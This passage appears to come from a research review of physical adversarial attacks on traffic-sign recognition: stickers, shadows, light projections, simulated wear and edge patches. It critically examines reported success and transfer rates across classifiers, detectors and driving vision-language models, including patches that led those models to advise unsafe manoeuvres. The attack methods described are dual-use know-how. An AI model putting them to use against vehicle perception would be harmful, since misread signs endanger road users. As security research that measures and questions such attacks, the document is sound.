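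### Cropped classifiers as stand-ins for cars

By autumn 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had reported that their RP2 stop signs worked from various distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the RP2 photographs and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues published example frames and videos but no detection rates, and considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

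This was in effect a transfer test. RP2 had crafted the signs using small classifiers trained on sign datasets, and the new targets were detectors trained on everyday photographs. The network, the training images and the task all changed, so the failure cannot be attributed to any one of them.

Lu and colleagues mainly blamed the difference between classification and detection. Classifier tests crop and resize the sign tightly, which removes much of the change in size and slant that a moving camera causes, so RP2's apparent robustness to distance and angle may have come partly from the cropping. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so an adversarial pattern reaches the labelling stage in a slightly different position each time.

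Image size may also matter. The RP2 classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels that the sign nearly filled, so an attacker may need to change only a few pixels to alter the label. According to Lu and colleagues, each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 by 64 pixels, and the detector could also use the scene around the sign. They proposed these explanations but did not test them separately.

They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) showed such an attack themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, using large perturbations. Their result did not address the narrower criticism of RP2's cropped tests.

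### Eight networks, two datasets, two attacks

Even among classifiers, it was hard to tell whether an attack's success depended on the network or its training images, because most researchers paired the LISA-CNN architecture with US signs and GTSRB-CNN with German ones. In 2024, Pavlitska and colleagues separated the two effects by training eight architectures on each dataset with the same settings.

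Three of the eight were established sign-recognition networks: LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN (called the small and large CNN here), and a CNN with a spatial transformer, a learned component that can shift, scale or rotate an image before the network labels it. The other five were general-purpose image classifiers: ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2.

The attack first found the part of the sign where changes had the most influence on the network, then optimised a perturbation $N$ inside that region. At each step the researchers randomly varied the rotation, position, brightness and saturation of the image, much as EOT does. They minimised

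$$L=\beta_1\sum_{i<j}(N_i-N_j)^2+\beta_2 L_{\text{reg}}+\beta_3 L_{\text{ce}}$$

where $N_i$ and $N_j$ are colour channels of the perturbation. The first term is smallest when the channels are equal, which pushes the perturbation towards white, grey and black, like dirt or graffiti. $L_{\text{reg}}$ limits the amount of change, and $L_{\text{ce}}$ falls as the network grows more confident in the attacker's chosen label. In the final optimisation, the *inconspicuous* attack used the colour term and the *visible* attack set its weight $\beta_1$ to zero, leaving the colours free.

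On digital images, the small CNN was the easiest network to fool. When the attack was designed to make a LISA stop sign look like a 45 mph speed limit, it gave the wrong label with 95% confidence for the inconspicuous version and 99% for the visible one. ResNet18 also gave the wrong label, with confidences of 31% and 89%. Both versions failed against MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2. The small CNN and MobileNetv2 had identical accuracy on clean LISA signs, so clean accuracy did not predict which network the attack would fool.

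### From screen to paper

Pavlitska and colleagues then printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera straight towards each one. They called this a drive-through test, though it involved no vehicle. The attack success rates below count only predictions of the label the attacker had chosen.

| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
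|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (LISA-CNN) | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| Large CNN (GTSRB-CNN) | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Spatial-transformer CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These results depend on both the architecture and the dataset. When trained on LISA, the small CNN gave the attacker's label every time, but when trained on GTSRB, it did so in under 2% of cases for the inconspicuous attack. The architecture also matters, because the three networks trained on LISA range from complete failure to complete resistance. An attack rate for "LISA-CNN" therefore describes that pairing of network and dataset.

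Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that LISA's small size makes networks trained on it easier to attack. Arnab and colleagues also found large differences between datasets. At its highest strength, their single-step attack left the segmentation network PSPNet with 28% of its clean score on varied internet photographs but only 2.5% on street scenes. They thought this might be because street scenes vary less. Neither study isolated the effect of dataset size or variety, so both explanations remain guesses.

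Attacks that succeed digitally can fail once printed. The spatial-transformer CNN classified the digital LISA stop sign as a 45 mph sign with 89% confidence under the inconspicuous attack and 99.99% under the visible one, but neither attack worked in print. The perturbations for this network were nearly invisible, and the printer or camera may have lost them, but Pavlitska and colleagues do not think this fully explains the failure. They write that attacks on this network worked in three of four printed cases, but their results show only one success.

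An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the attacker's chosen label, so a network with a 0% rate may still have misclassified the sign. For example, if the attacker wanted a speed limit and the network labelled an altered stop sign as a yield sign, the attack counted as a failure. This matters most for the GTSRB networks, which often had trouble with clean signs. On the digital image of an unaltered stop sign, the large CNN had only 8% confidence in its top label. The researchers checked that no network gave the attacker's label to an unaltered print, but did not report how often each network recognised that print as a stop sign.

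The physical evidence is also limited. Each rate comes from one printed design, viewed from straight ahead against a plain wall, and the paper does not give the number of frames. The researchers did not repeat the optimisation to see how much a second perturbation for the same network would differ. The difference between 0% and 100% is large enough to take seriously, but the one between 52% and 61% may be due to chance.

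### Two reused targets

Drawing on their 2023 survey of the field, Pavlitska and colleagues criticize researchers in a later study for repeatedly testing new attacks on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Examples include the shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues, the attention-based attack by Chi and colleagues and a 2024 attack with natural light. If these two networks are unusually easy to fool, the high success rates may be due more to the networks than to the attacks. Some researchers have used other models, including Irshad and colleagues, who later used ResNet-18 and MaxViT.

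The criticism is well supported for LISA-CNN, which was the easiest network to fool both on screen and on paper. Low image resolution cannot explain the difference, because all eight networks used 32-by-32-pixel images.

The evidence that GTSRB-CNN is unusually easy to fool is weaker. When it was used with German signs, as it usually is, printed attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. In the digital test, the inconspicuous attack on a 30 km/h sign never changed the sign's label. Pavlitska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their digital and physical tests showed all three established networks to be more vulnerable than the general-purpose ones. They printed no signs for the general-purpose networks, so that comparison is based on digital images of two signs. There is good reason to be suspicious of a high success rate on LISA-CNN alone, but less reason to discount one on GTSRB-CNN.

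### Vulnerability is not transfer

These results show how networks differ in vulnerability to attacks designed for them, but they don't measure transfer between networks. Pavlitska and colleagues appear to have tested each perturbation only on the network they made it for. The perturbations they picture look different from one network to the next, and they report no test of one network's perturbation on another.

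The diagonal, where each network is attacked with perturbations optimised against it, still gives some guidance. A network that withstands these attacks will probably withstand perturbations optimised against a different network, so the diagonal success rate is a rough ceiling for transfer to that network. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of surrogate pairs on YOLOv5 is an exception. A network that is easy to attack directly may also be easy to attack by transfer, but the 100% rates on LISA-CNN do not show whether the same prints would fool the large CNN or the spatial-transformer CNN.

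The missing measurements could have been made without printing anything new. The drive-through tests covered twelve combinations of network, dataset and attack. Running the footage from each combination through the other two networks trained on the same dataset would have given 24 transfer rates. If success is specific to the model, most of those rates should be close to the networks' error rates on clean signs, even where the perturbation had always fooled the network it was designed for.

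## Transfer between classifiers

Irshad and colleagues published the kind of transfer table that the drive-through study lacked, covering four attacks, eight network architectures and two datasets. The architectures include the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the transformer-based networks ViT-B, Swin-B and MaxViT, which compare patches of an image with one another. The work first appeared in 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in May 2026.

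Three of the attacks use light: laser beams, reflected light and the triangular shadows of Zhong and colleagues. The fourth, the team's own AdvWT (adversarial wear and tear), imitates damage. Of the two datasets, Hybrid has 604 test images in 14 classes, and GTSRB-HQ has 309 high-quality GTSRB images in 10 classes. All the transfer results come from digital images.

### How AdvWT searches for damage

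AdvWT uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another classifies them as real or generated. After training on photographs of damaged and undamaged signs, the generator can redraw a clean sign as a damaged one. A list of numbers, the *style code*, controls what the damage looks like. Training also penalises changes to the sign's content, so a damaged 50 sign should still show a 50.

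The attack begins with a random style code. The generator draws the sign with that damage, and the surrogate labels the result. The attack then samples 30 new codes $s$ from a range around the current code $s_k$:

$$s_k-\alpha_k|s_k|\;\le\; s\;\le\; s_k+\alpha_k|s_k|$$

The limits apply to each number in the code separately, so large numbers can change more than small ones. The generator draws a sign for each new code, and the surrogate labels it. If any label differs from the first label, the search stops. Otherwise the attack keeps the code that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in the first label, increases $\alpha$ and samples again. The value of $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1.5 in 15 steps, so the attack tries at most 450 codes per sign.

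The search queries only the surrogate, so errors on the other networks measure transfer. A larger $\alpha$ usually means heavier damage, so signs that are still classified correctly under light damage end up more heavily damaged.

On Hybrid, AdvWT fooled ResNet-18 with 96.2% of the images and ResNet-50 with 85.8%. On GTSRB-HQ, the rates were 99.7% and 92.2%. The damage also looked fairly natural. In a test with 32 people, AdvWT images scored 3.66 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.17 for photographs of real signs and 1.66 for the shadow attack.

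### How much survives a change of network

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate on Hybrid, shadows fooled ResNet-18 on 73.7% of the images but the other networks on only 31.8% on average. AdvWT's success rate fell from 96.2% to 51.2%. Shadows lost more than half of their effect and AdvWT a little less than half, even though all the networks were trained on the same images.

Irshad and colleagues argue that AdvWT transfers well because its changes are varied and spread out. One of their measures is Fourier entropy, which is high when a perturbation mixes coarse and fine patterns running in many directions. They cite earlier work linking such perturbations to weaknesses that many networks share. They also measured coverage, the share of pixels that change by more than a set amount, and the largest-region ratio, the share of the altered area that lies in its largest connected piece.

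| Attack | Mean transfer rate from ResNet-18 | Fourier entropy | Coverage | Largest-region ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 26% | 4.5 | 26.6% | 0.68 |
| Shadow | 31.8% | 10.4 | 27.0% | 0.52 |
| AdvWT | 51.2% | 16.5 | 35.1% | 0.28 |
| Reflected light | 54.1% | 14.2 | 49.3% | 0.46 |

Judging by entropy and the largest-region ratio, AdvWT should transfer best, but reflected light transferred slightly better. Of the three measures, only coverage ranks all four attacks in the order of how well they transferred. A simpler explanation is therefore that attacks transfer better when they alter more of the sign. The detector results are consistent with this, since a poster lost less in transfer than two stickers did. But four attacks are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in many other ways.

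### Correcting for clean errors

These transfer rates also include mistakes that the target makes without any attack. Let $e$ be the target's clean error rate and $r$ the share of correctly read images that the attack turns into errors. If every image that the target misreads when clean stays misread under attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) counts those images, then

$$\text{ASR}=e+(1-e)\,r \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\text{ASR}-e}{1-e}$$

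The correction can change which network looks more vulnerable. Shadows crafted on ResNet-18 had a higher success rate on Swin-B (27.98%) than on ResNet-50 (16.23%), but Swin-B also misread more of the clean images (17.38%, compared with 2.15% for ResNet-50). The counts below are calculated from these rates and the 604 test images.

| Target | Errors with shadows | Errors when clean | Extra errors | Images read correctly when clean | Corrected rate |
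|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 169 | 105 | 64 | 499 | 12.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 98 | 13 | 85 | 591 | 14.4% |

After the correction, ResNet-50 is slightly more vulnerable than Swin-B. This reversal is fragile because it depends on the assumption that adding a shadow never fixes an error a network made on the clean image. If shadows had fixed just 8 of Swin-B's 105 clean-image errors and none of ResNet-50's, Swin-B would again be the more vulnerable network.

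Without the assumption, the formula gives only the lowest possible value of $r$. The highest is $\text{ASR}/(1-e)$, reached if the attack corrects every clean error. The true rate could be anywhere from 12.8% to 33.9% for Swin-B, but only from 14.4% to 16.6% for ResNet-50. A high clean error rate therefore makes a transfer result much less informative, even after correction.

The assumption fails in at least one case. Shadows crafted on ViT-B had a success rate of 2.98% on ResNet-18, which misreads 3.48% of clean images, so the formula gives a negative rate. Either some shadows helped ResNet-18 read the sign, or the count left out some images that ResNet-18 misreads even without a shadow.

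The second possibility is plausible because the number of images counted seems to vary with the surrogate. The rates for AdvWT crafted on ResNet-50 fit a total of about 520 images rather than 604, which is close to the 518 images with which AdvWT fooled ResNet-50. As with the laser attack on MaxViT, these rates seem to cover only images that fooled the surrogate. Comparing rates across surrogates is therefore risky, though targets can still be compared for a single surrogate.

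The GTSRB-HQ results also almost certainly contain a misprint. One transfer rate is printed as 79.06%, but the average printed for its row is 12.25%. No whole number of images out of 309 gives 79.06%, whereas 28 out of 309 gives 9.06%, which produces the printed average. Anyone quoting the highest transfer rate on GTSRB-HQ could pick up the misprinted number by mistake.

### Does the search matter, or only the damage?

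AdvWT's success rate on a given target barely changes across several of the surrogates. Irshad and colleagues take AdvWT's transfer as evidence of weaknesses that the networks share. Shared weaknesses could explain this pattern, but so could damage severe enough to make signs hard to read. In that case, any equally severe damage might cause similar errors, and the search on the surrogate would add little.

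A control could separate the two explanations by testing the same targets on signs with random damage of the same severity. Suppose a target misread 51% of the AdvWT signs. If it misread 10% of the randomly damaged signs, the search would account for about 41 percentage points. If it misread 45%, the search would account for only about six. Random shadows with the same darkness and area would provide the equivalent test for the shadow attack, but Irshad and colleagues report neither control.

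They could have obtained part of it from the attack itself, which begins by running the surrogate on a sign with random damage. The share of wrong labels at this step would have shown how often random damage alone fools the surrogate. The attack treats this first label as correct and searches for an image that gets a different one, so when the first label is wrong, the search could stop at an image that the surrogate classifies correctly.

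The search sometimes seems to have contributed little to the attack's success. On GTSRB-HQ, a successful attack on the undefended classifier took 31.5 queries on average, and each round uses 30 codes. Many attacks therefore probably ended in the first round, where every candidate is a small random variation on a random starting code. On Hybrid, the average was 167 queries, or five to six rounds, so the search seems to have mattered more there.

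Real damage seems to be less harmful. A classifier trained without special precautions classified 90.1% of real damaged signs correctly, so ordinary wear caused errors in at most about 10% of cases. Adding AdvWT images to its training raised its accuracy to 95.4%, which suggests that the generated damage resembles real damage in ways that affect classification. Adding standard image corruptions instead raised it to 93.4%, so much of the gain did not require realistic damage. A typical worn sign may be less damaged than an AdvWT image, so the 10% error rate on real signs can't replace a control with equally severe damage.

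Gao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared optimised image changes with unoptimised ones, though on sign detectors rather than classifiers. Gao repeatedly adjusted 200 images to fool a version of Faster R-CNN, and the detector's failure rate rose from 27% after the first round to 61% after the tenth. As a control, Gao added changes of the same average strength that weren't based on the detector's responses.

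The optimised images also caused more failures than the control images on three other detectors, so the search's effect partly transferred, but the gap was much smaller than on the detector that guided the search. In a separate test, Gao digitally placed two small patches at random on each sign in 600 images, and 20% of the resulting detections were wrong or missing. A transfer rate of 20% or 30% may therefore not show that an attack transferred, because randomly placed patches might have done nearly as well.

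Irshad and colleagues also tested AdvWT on printed signs, but they did not test whether the same print fools a second network. They printed clean and damaged versions of a 50 km/h speed-limit sign, photographed them indoors and outdoors with a phone, and ran the photographs through a trained classifier. They present example photographs with the predicted labels and confidence scores. These examples show that AdvWT can survive printing, but not how often it does.

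### A second test of shadows and stickers

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) report independent transfer results in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, although their main purpose was to test a defence. They crafted shadows, patches of natural light and RP2 stickers against GTSRB-CNN, then ran the same attacked images through four other networks trained on clean GTSRB images.

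They report accuracy rather than attack success. The corrected transfer rates below are therefore the proportion by which accuracy falls, or one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. This calculation relies on the same assumption about clean errors and on the clean and altered image sets being otherwise comparable.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Shadows | Natural light | RP2 stickers |
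|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 36.1% | 21.1% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 41.0% | 23.2% | 42.5% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% | 28.6% | 24.0% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 40.5% |

The shadow rates average 34%, close to the 31.8% that Irshad and colleagues found with a different surrogate and dataset. Zhong and colleagues' shadows fooled GTSRB-CNN itself on 90.47% of images, so the attack again seems to lose much of its effect when the network changes. The comparison is rough, because each team trained its own networks and the two may have attacked different images. There is also no control with random shadows, which might have caused some of the same errors.

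The two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, resisted shadows and stickers better than the ResNets did, but not natural light, to which ViT-B/16 was the most vulnerable of the four. A network that resists one kind of transferred attack may therefore be a poor choice against another.

Training can affect transfer as much as architecture does. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' defence, LAMDA, trains the network to produce image features that match a written description of the correct sign, including details such as its shape, colours and symbols. It needs no attacked images. LAMDA reduced the corrected shadow rate for ViT-B/16 from 31% to 24%. Adding Gaussian blur and noise to the training images, a method meant to make networks more robust, raised the rate to 52%.

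This range, from 24% to 52%, is wider than the range across all four architectures with ordinary training, so an attacker who correctly guesses that a car uses ViT-B/16 would still know little about how well a shadow will transfer to it. The range also complicates the shared-feature argument, because these versions of ViT-B/16 had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, yet the transferred shadows affected them very differently.

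### Patches around the edge of the sign

*The Outline of Deception*, released in November 2025, presents TSEP-Attack, which changes only a narrow ring around the edge of a sign. This is meant to leave the number or symbol untouched, since drivers look there first. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and software turns this into a ring whose width is 4% of the image's shorter side. On average the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels.

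A second network, the generator, fills the ring with a pattern. It receives random noise, the shape of the ring, the original image and a sample of the sign's own texture, and learns to modify that texture. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{colour}}+g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{texture}}$$

The first term is the surrogate's score for the true class, averaged over four random changes in angle, size, brightness and contrast. The second penalises colours that stand out from the sign, and the third penalises unnatural texture. $\Delta E$ measures the visible colour difference between the ring and its surroundings. The weight $g$ stays near zero until that difference is small, so the generator matches the colours first and refines the texture later. No part of the formula is designed to improve transfer.

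The team tested four networks on TSRD, a Chinese traffic-sign dataset. All four classified all 265 test images correctly before the attack, so the results need no correction for errors on unaltered images. The patches had success rates of 80% to 92% on the networks used to craft them.

The team tested transfer only on altered images that had already fooled the surrogate, and the highest transfer rate was 74.0%. The patches had failed on 8% to 20% of the original images, so a rate over all attacked images would probably be lower. The team also took ten successful examples for each sign class, but the test set had only five images per class. Some of the ten must be different patches on the same photograph, which reduces the independent evidence.

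Patches crafted on the other three networks transferred poorly to GTSRB-CNN, while patches crafted on GTSRB-CNN transferred best. The team suggests that architectural differences explain GTSRB-CNN's resistance. But the difference between two architectures is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why attacks transfer well one way and badly the other. One possibility, which nobody has tested, is that GTSRB-CNN relies on broad features that the other networks also use, while they rely on additional features that it does not use. The poor transfer to GTSRB-CNN is also another reason to doubt that it is always an easy target.

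The TSEP team, unlike Irshad and colleagues, tested transfer on printed signs. They printed signs with patches crafted on GTSRB-CNN, photographed them with a phone, and ran the cropped photographs through all four networks. All four had classified the matching photographs of clean signs correctly. The patches fooled GTSRB-CNN in 78.3% of the photographs, ResNet-50 in 51.7%, ResNet-18 in 46.7% and MobileNetV3 in 43.3%. The success rates on the other three networks were therefore between 55% and 66% of the rate on GTSRB-CNN.

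This is some of the clearest evidence that a physical perturbation can transfer between sign classifiers, because neither errors on clean signs nor the printing process can explain the wrong labels. But the test conditions favoured transfer, because the team chose the patches that had transferred best on screen, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from no more than 1.5 metres away. The four rates are consistent with 180 photographs, perhaps of ten signs photographed 18 times each, so a few unusual signs could have shifted the rates considerably. A print with a random pattern in the ring would have shown how much of the effect came from covering the edge.

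### The same photographs, several networks

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests transfer with an infrared display, which is visible to a camera but not to a person. The researchers placed a 30-centimetre-wide display in front of real signs, photographed them from 5 to 20 metres, and gave the same images to several classifiers.

The attack on a stop sign failed on most of the networks at 5 metres but worked on most of them from 10 metres onwards. The attack on a 30 km/h sign worked on most networks even at close range. Transfer rates measured at one distance, or for one sign, could therefore misrepresent which networks an attack transfers to. Part of the effect may again come from the display itself, because even an unoptimised bright shape can obscure the sign behind it.

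### Vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in camera images and output text. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say they observed that such models were highly robust to unfamiliar adversarial images, which is why they used language in LAMDA. If this robustness extends to altered signs, perturbations crafted on small classifiers may transfer poorly to these systems.

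However, perturbations crafted on one vision-language model can transfer well to another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a simulator. They optimised patches for each model by querying it, then placed them on a bus shelter near a crosswalk and on a highway billboard. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave unsafe advice, such as telling the car to accelerate towards a pedestrian or turn right towards a barrier.

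They report transfer rates of 73% to 91%, calculated by dividing an attack's success rate on another model by its success rate on the model it was crafted on. An attack that works 80% of the time on its surrogate and 60% on its target therefore has a transfer rate of 75%. By this measure, the shadows crafted on ResNet-18 have a transfer rate of 43% and AdvWT has one of 53%. The driving models still show stronger transfer than the classifiers, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with AdvWT's raw 51% would suggest.

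Fernandez and colleagues found that patches transferred best between Dolphins and LeapVAD, in both directions, and they attribute this to the models' image encoders, which are based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This fits the shared-feature argument, because developers who reuse a public encoder also reuse its learned features. But the study tested only three models, and only these two share this kind of encoder, so other similarities between them could explain the result. The patches also left every road sign unchanged and were designed to alter driving advice, which is a different task from making a model misread a stop sign or a speed limit.

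## Transfer between datasets and sign designs

In most tests of transfer between sign classifiers, the surrogate and target networks were trained on the same photographs. A car's network will have been trained on different photographs, perhaps from a country where the signs look different.

### Three tests under one name

Researchers use three kinds of experiment as evidence that an attack works across datasets. The most common is to repeat the whole attack on a second dataset, as Eykholt and colleagues did by making separate stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. In the drive-by tests reported in that study's 2017 preprint, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, the stickers produced the chosen label in 84.8% of the sampled frames on LISA-CNN and 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN. Irshad and colleagues also ran AdvWT separately on Hybrid and GTSRB-HQ. These results show that a method of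 making perturbations works on more than one dataset, but they don't measure transfer, because no perturbation made for one dataset is tested on the other.

Researchers can also test whether a perturbation depends on the photographs used to make it by keeping the model and applying the perturbation to images from another dataset. Zhu and colleagues claim "cross-dataset transferability" for AdvAD partly on the basis of such a test. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs on which they had not trained the patch. Their three detectors averaged an mAP of 22.7 with the AdvAD patch and 39.0 with a plain white one. The patch therefore did more than cover part of each object, but they had used two of the three detectors to train it, and it was not made for road signs.

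The remaining experiment tests the same altered sign on a model trained on different data. It is the closest to an attack on a car, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because a model with different training data usually has a different architecture too.

### The Targeted Attention Attack

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether a perturbation works on another country's signs. In *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition*, they took perturbations learned on US signs from LISA and added them to German signs from GTSRB.

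Their Targeted Attention Attack (TAA) learns a single perturbation for all images of one type of sign. A separate network first produces an attention map, which gives each part of the sign a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much it matters for classification. TAA uses the map of the class it wants to imitate, so an attack that turns a stop sign into a 45 mph sign concentrates on the regions that matter for recognising a 45 mph sign. It then minimises

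$$\lambda\lVert A_t\cdot\delta\rVert_2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\big[J(f(x+A_t\cdot\delta),\,y_t)\big]$$

where $A_t$ is the attention map, $\delta$ the perturbation and $X$ the set of training images. $J$ measures how far the classifier's output $f$ is from the attacker's label $y_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large perturbation. RP2, the method that Yang and colleagues compared with TAA, uses a mask in which every weight is 0 or 1, and the attacker has to tidy it by hand into sticker-like shapes.

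Yang and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers on the 26 LISA sign types that had more than 40 images each. It classified 94.1% of the test images correctly. They used 1,457 images of stop signs to learn a perturbation that would get them classified as 45 mph speed limits, and tested it on 364 others. A second perturbation, meant to turn pedestrian-crossing signs into 65 mph speed limits for the classifier, was learned from 868 images and tested on 217. They then added the same perturbations to 240 stop signs and 60 pedestrian signs from GTSRB. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's label.

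| Attack | Method | US signs (LISA) | German signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop to 45 mph | TAA | 100% | 86.7% |
| Stop to 45 mph | RP2 | 91.8% | 53.8% |
| Pedestrian crossing to 65 mph | TAA | 99.1% | 36.7% |
| Pedestrian crossing to 65 mph | RP2 | 88.9% | 18.3% |

TAA transferred better than RP2 for both signs, although its perturbations were about 30% smaller by the measure in the formula, so larger perturbations cannot explain its advantage.

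Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results on pedestrian signs to differences in design. The US and German signs differ greatly in shape and colour, and only the walking figure in the middle looks similar. Stop signs are red octagons with the word "STOP" in both countries, which is consistent with their much higher transfer rates.

Their separate test on other networks suggests that sign design is only part of the reason. They trained three variants of the original classifier. CNN-2 adds a convolutional layer and a nonlinear layer, CNN-3 adds only a nonlinear layer, and CNN-4 replaces one standard nonlinear function with another.

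| Target network | Stop, RP2 | Stop, TAA | Pedestrian, RP2 | Pedestrian, TAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-2 | 77.2% | 65.1% | 38.7% | 59.9% |
| CNN-3 | 73.9% | 89.3% | 12.4% | 41.0% |
| CNN-4 | 88.7% | 95.9% | 38.2% | 74.2% |

The pedestrian attacks also transferred worse than the stop-sign attacks here, even though the country did not change. Adding one nonlinear layer cut RP2's success on pedestrian signs from 88.9% to 12.4%, a bigger drop than the move to German signs caused. The pedestrian perturbations seem fragile in general. The three target models were closely related to the surrogate, so these rates probably overstate transfer to a very different network.

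Another problem with the German pedestrian results is that they probably include signs that the classifier misread before the attack. Yang and colleagues define the success rate as counting only images that the classifier reads correctly before the attack. But 36.7% and 18.3% correspond to 22 and 11 images out of 60, and no smaller total fits both. These rates fit the definition only if the network read all 60 German signs correctly, which seems doubtful because it was trained on a very different US design. Yang and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the German signs, so it is unclear how often the attack changed a correct answer.

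They also do not describe a classifier trained on GTSRB. The test seems to have changed only the images, as if a car with US software were driving in Germany. A car sold in Germany would presumably use a classifier trained on German signs, and we cannot tell from this test whether the perturbations would fool it.

No later preprint appears to have repeated this design. Pavlitska and colleagues adapted parts of TAA for their own attack four years later, but they made new perturbations for each dataset. The 86.7% for stop signs therefore remains a single early result, from one perturbation on one small network. It is also a digital result. Yang and colleagues printed altered signs and photographed them in four settings, but they report no printed test on the German design.

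### Why the test is difficult

Researchers rarely move a perturbation between datasets because signs with the same meaning can differ in shape and colour. The US pedestrian sign is a yellow diamond with a black walking figure, while the corresponding warning sign in GTSRB is a white triangle with a red border. If both signs fill a square image, the left and right corners of the diamond lie outside the triangle, so a perturbation that covers those corners would land partly on the background of the German image. Software can still add that part, but nobody could stick it on the real sign. A grey patch also changes a yellow surface differently from a white one.

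A dataset may also lack the attacker's target label. Yang and colleagues wanted a pedestrian sign to be read as a 65 mph speed limit, but GTSRB has no class for a limit of 65 or 45 mph. A network trained on GTSRB cannot output either label, so an attack targeting one of them would score 0% even if the network misread every sign. This may be why Eykholt and colleagues chose "Speed Limit 80" as the target for GTSRB-CNN. A researcher could instead count any wrong label as a success, but the resulting rate would not be comparable with a targeted rate on LISA.

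Two studies that both use LISA may not share labels either, because research teams discard different numbers of its rare sign types. A perturbation aimed at one of these signs could therefore have no matching class in another team's LISA network.

Image size is a problem mainly in digital tests. TAA's perturbation is a 32 by 32 grid of values, so researchers have to enlarge it before adding it to a bigger image, which can blur the pattern. GTSRB images also vary in size and are not always square. Resizing them to a square distorts some signs more than others, which can shift a perturbation relative to the symbol it was meant to cover. Physical tests avoid much of this because the perturbation is part of the sign and each model resizes the same photograph in its own way.

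### One stop sign, differently trained models

*SLAP* (2020) describes such a physical test. The researchers projected light patterns onto a real stop sign, 60 centimetres wide, and filmed it with a phone from different distances and angles. They optimised each pattern for one of four models: LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN, or the general-purpose detectors YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. They ran the same frames through the other three. The table gives the share of frames in which each model failed to recognise the stop sign in dim indoor light. The diagonal shows the results on the surrogate, the model for which the pattern was optimised.

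| Pattern crafted on | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 6.8% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 51.4% | 99.9% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 21.5% | 0% | 100% | 73.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 15.5% | 0% | 98.7% | 97.1% |

Patterns transferred well between the two detectors and much less well between detectors and sign classifiers. Under the shared-feature argument, similar training data would explain this. But the detectors also share a task and an input size of 416 by 416 pixels, whereas the classifiers label small crops of 32 by 32, and the effects of task and input size cannot be separated from the effect of training data using this table.

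*SLAP* used LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN networks downloaded from the RP2 team. Both were trained on LISA's US photographs of stop signs, so the stop-sign results probably don't test transfer between US and German training data. Even so, the LISA-CNN pattern fooled GTSRB-CNN in only 6.8% of frames, compared with 51.4% in the other direction. *SLAP* suggests that patterns crafted on more complex models transfer better, and GTSRB-CNN has more than 20 times as many parameters as LISA-CNN. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few models.

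The researchers also submitted frames to Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose training data is not public. In dim light, it missed the stop sign in 72% to 100% of the frames, depending on the pattern. The researchers used only frames taken within 6 metres of the sign, because the service missed most clean signs beyond that distance, and they do not give its error rate for clean signs at closer range.

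Results in brighter light suggest that this missing baseline matters. There, the pattern crafted on GTSRB-CNN fooled that model in only 7.2% of frames, yet Google Vision missed the sign in 21.1%. Some of Google Vision's errors probably had little to do with transfer, since the projected light may have obscured the sign. There was no control with a random pattern of equal brightness.

### One sticker for several signs

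An attacker might get around differences in sign design by finding one pattern that works on every design. A universal perturbation is a single change meant to cause errors on many images. TAA's perturbations are universal across photographs of one sign type. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, tried to make plain black or white rectangles that work across sign types when placed in the same position on each sign.

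They took three Street View images, one each of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and found the area common to all three. They tried every position within that area for one or two rectangles, with widths and heights from 5% to 50% of the sign's size, and chose the position where LISA-CNN was, on average, most confident in a wrong label. All the stickers were digital edits.

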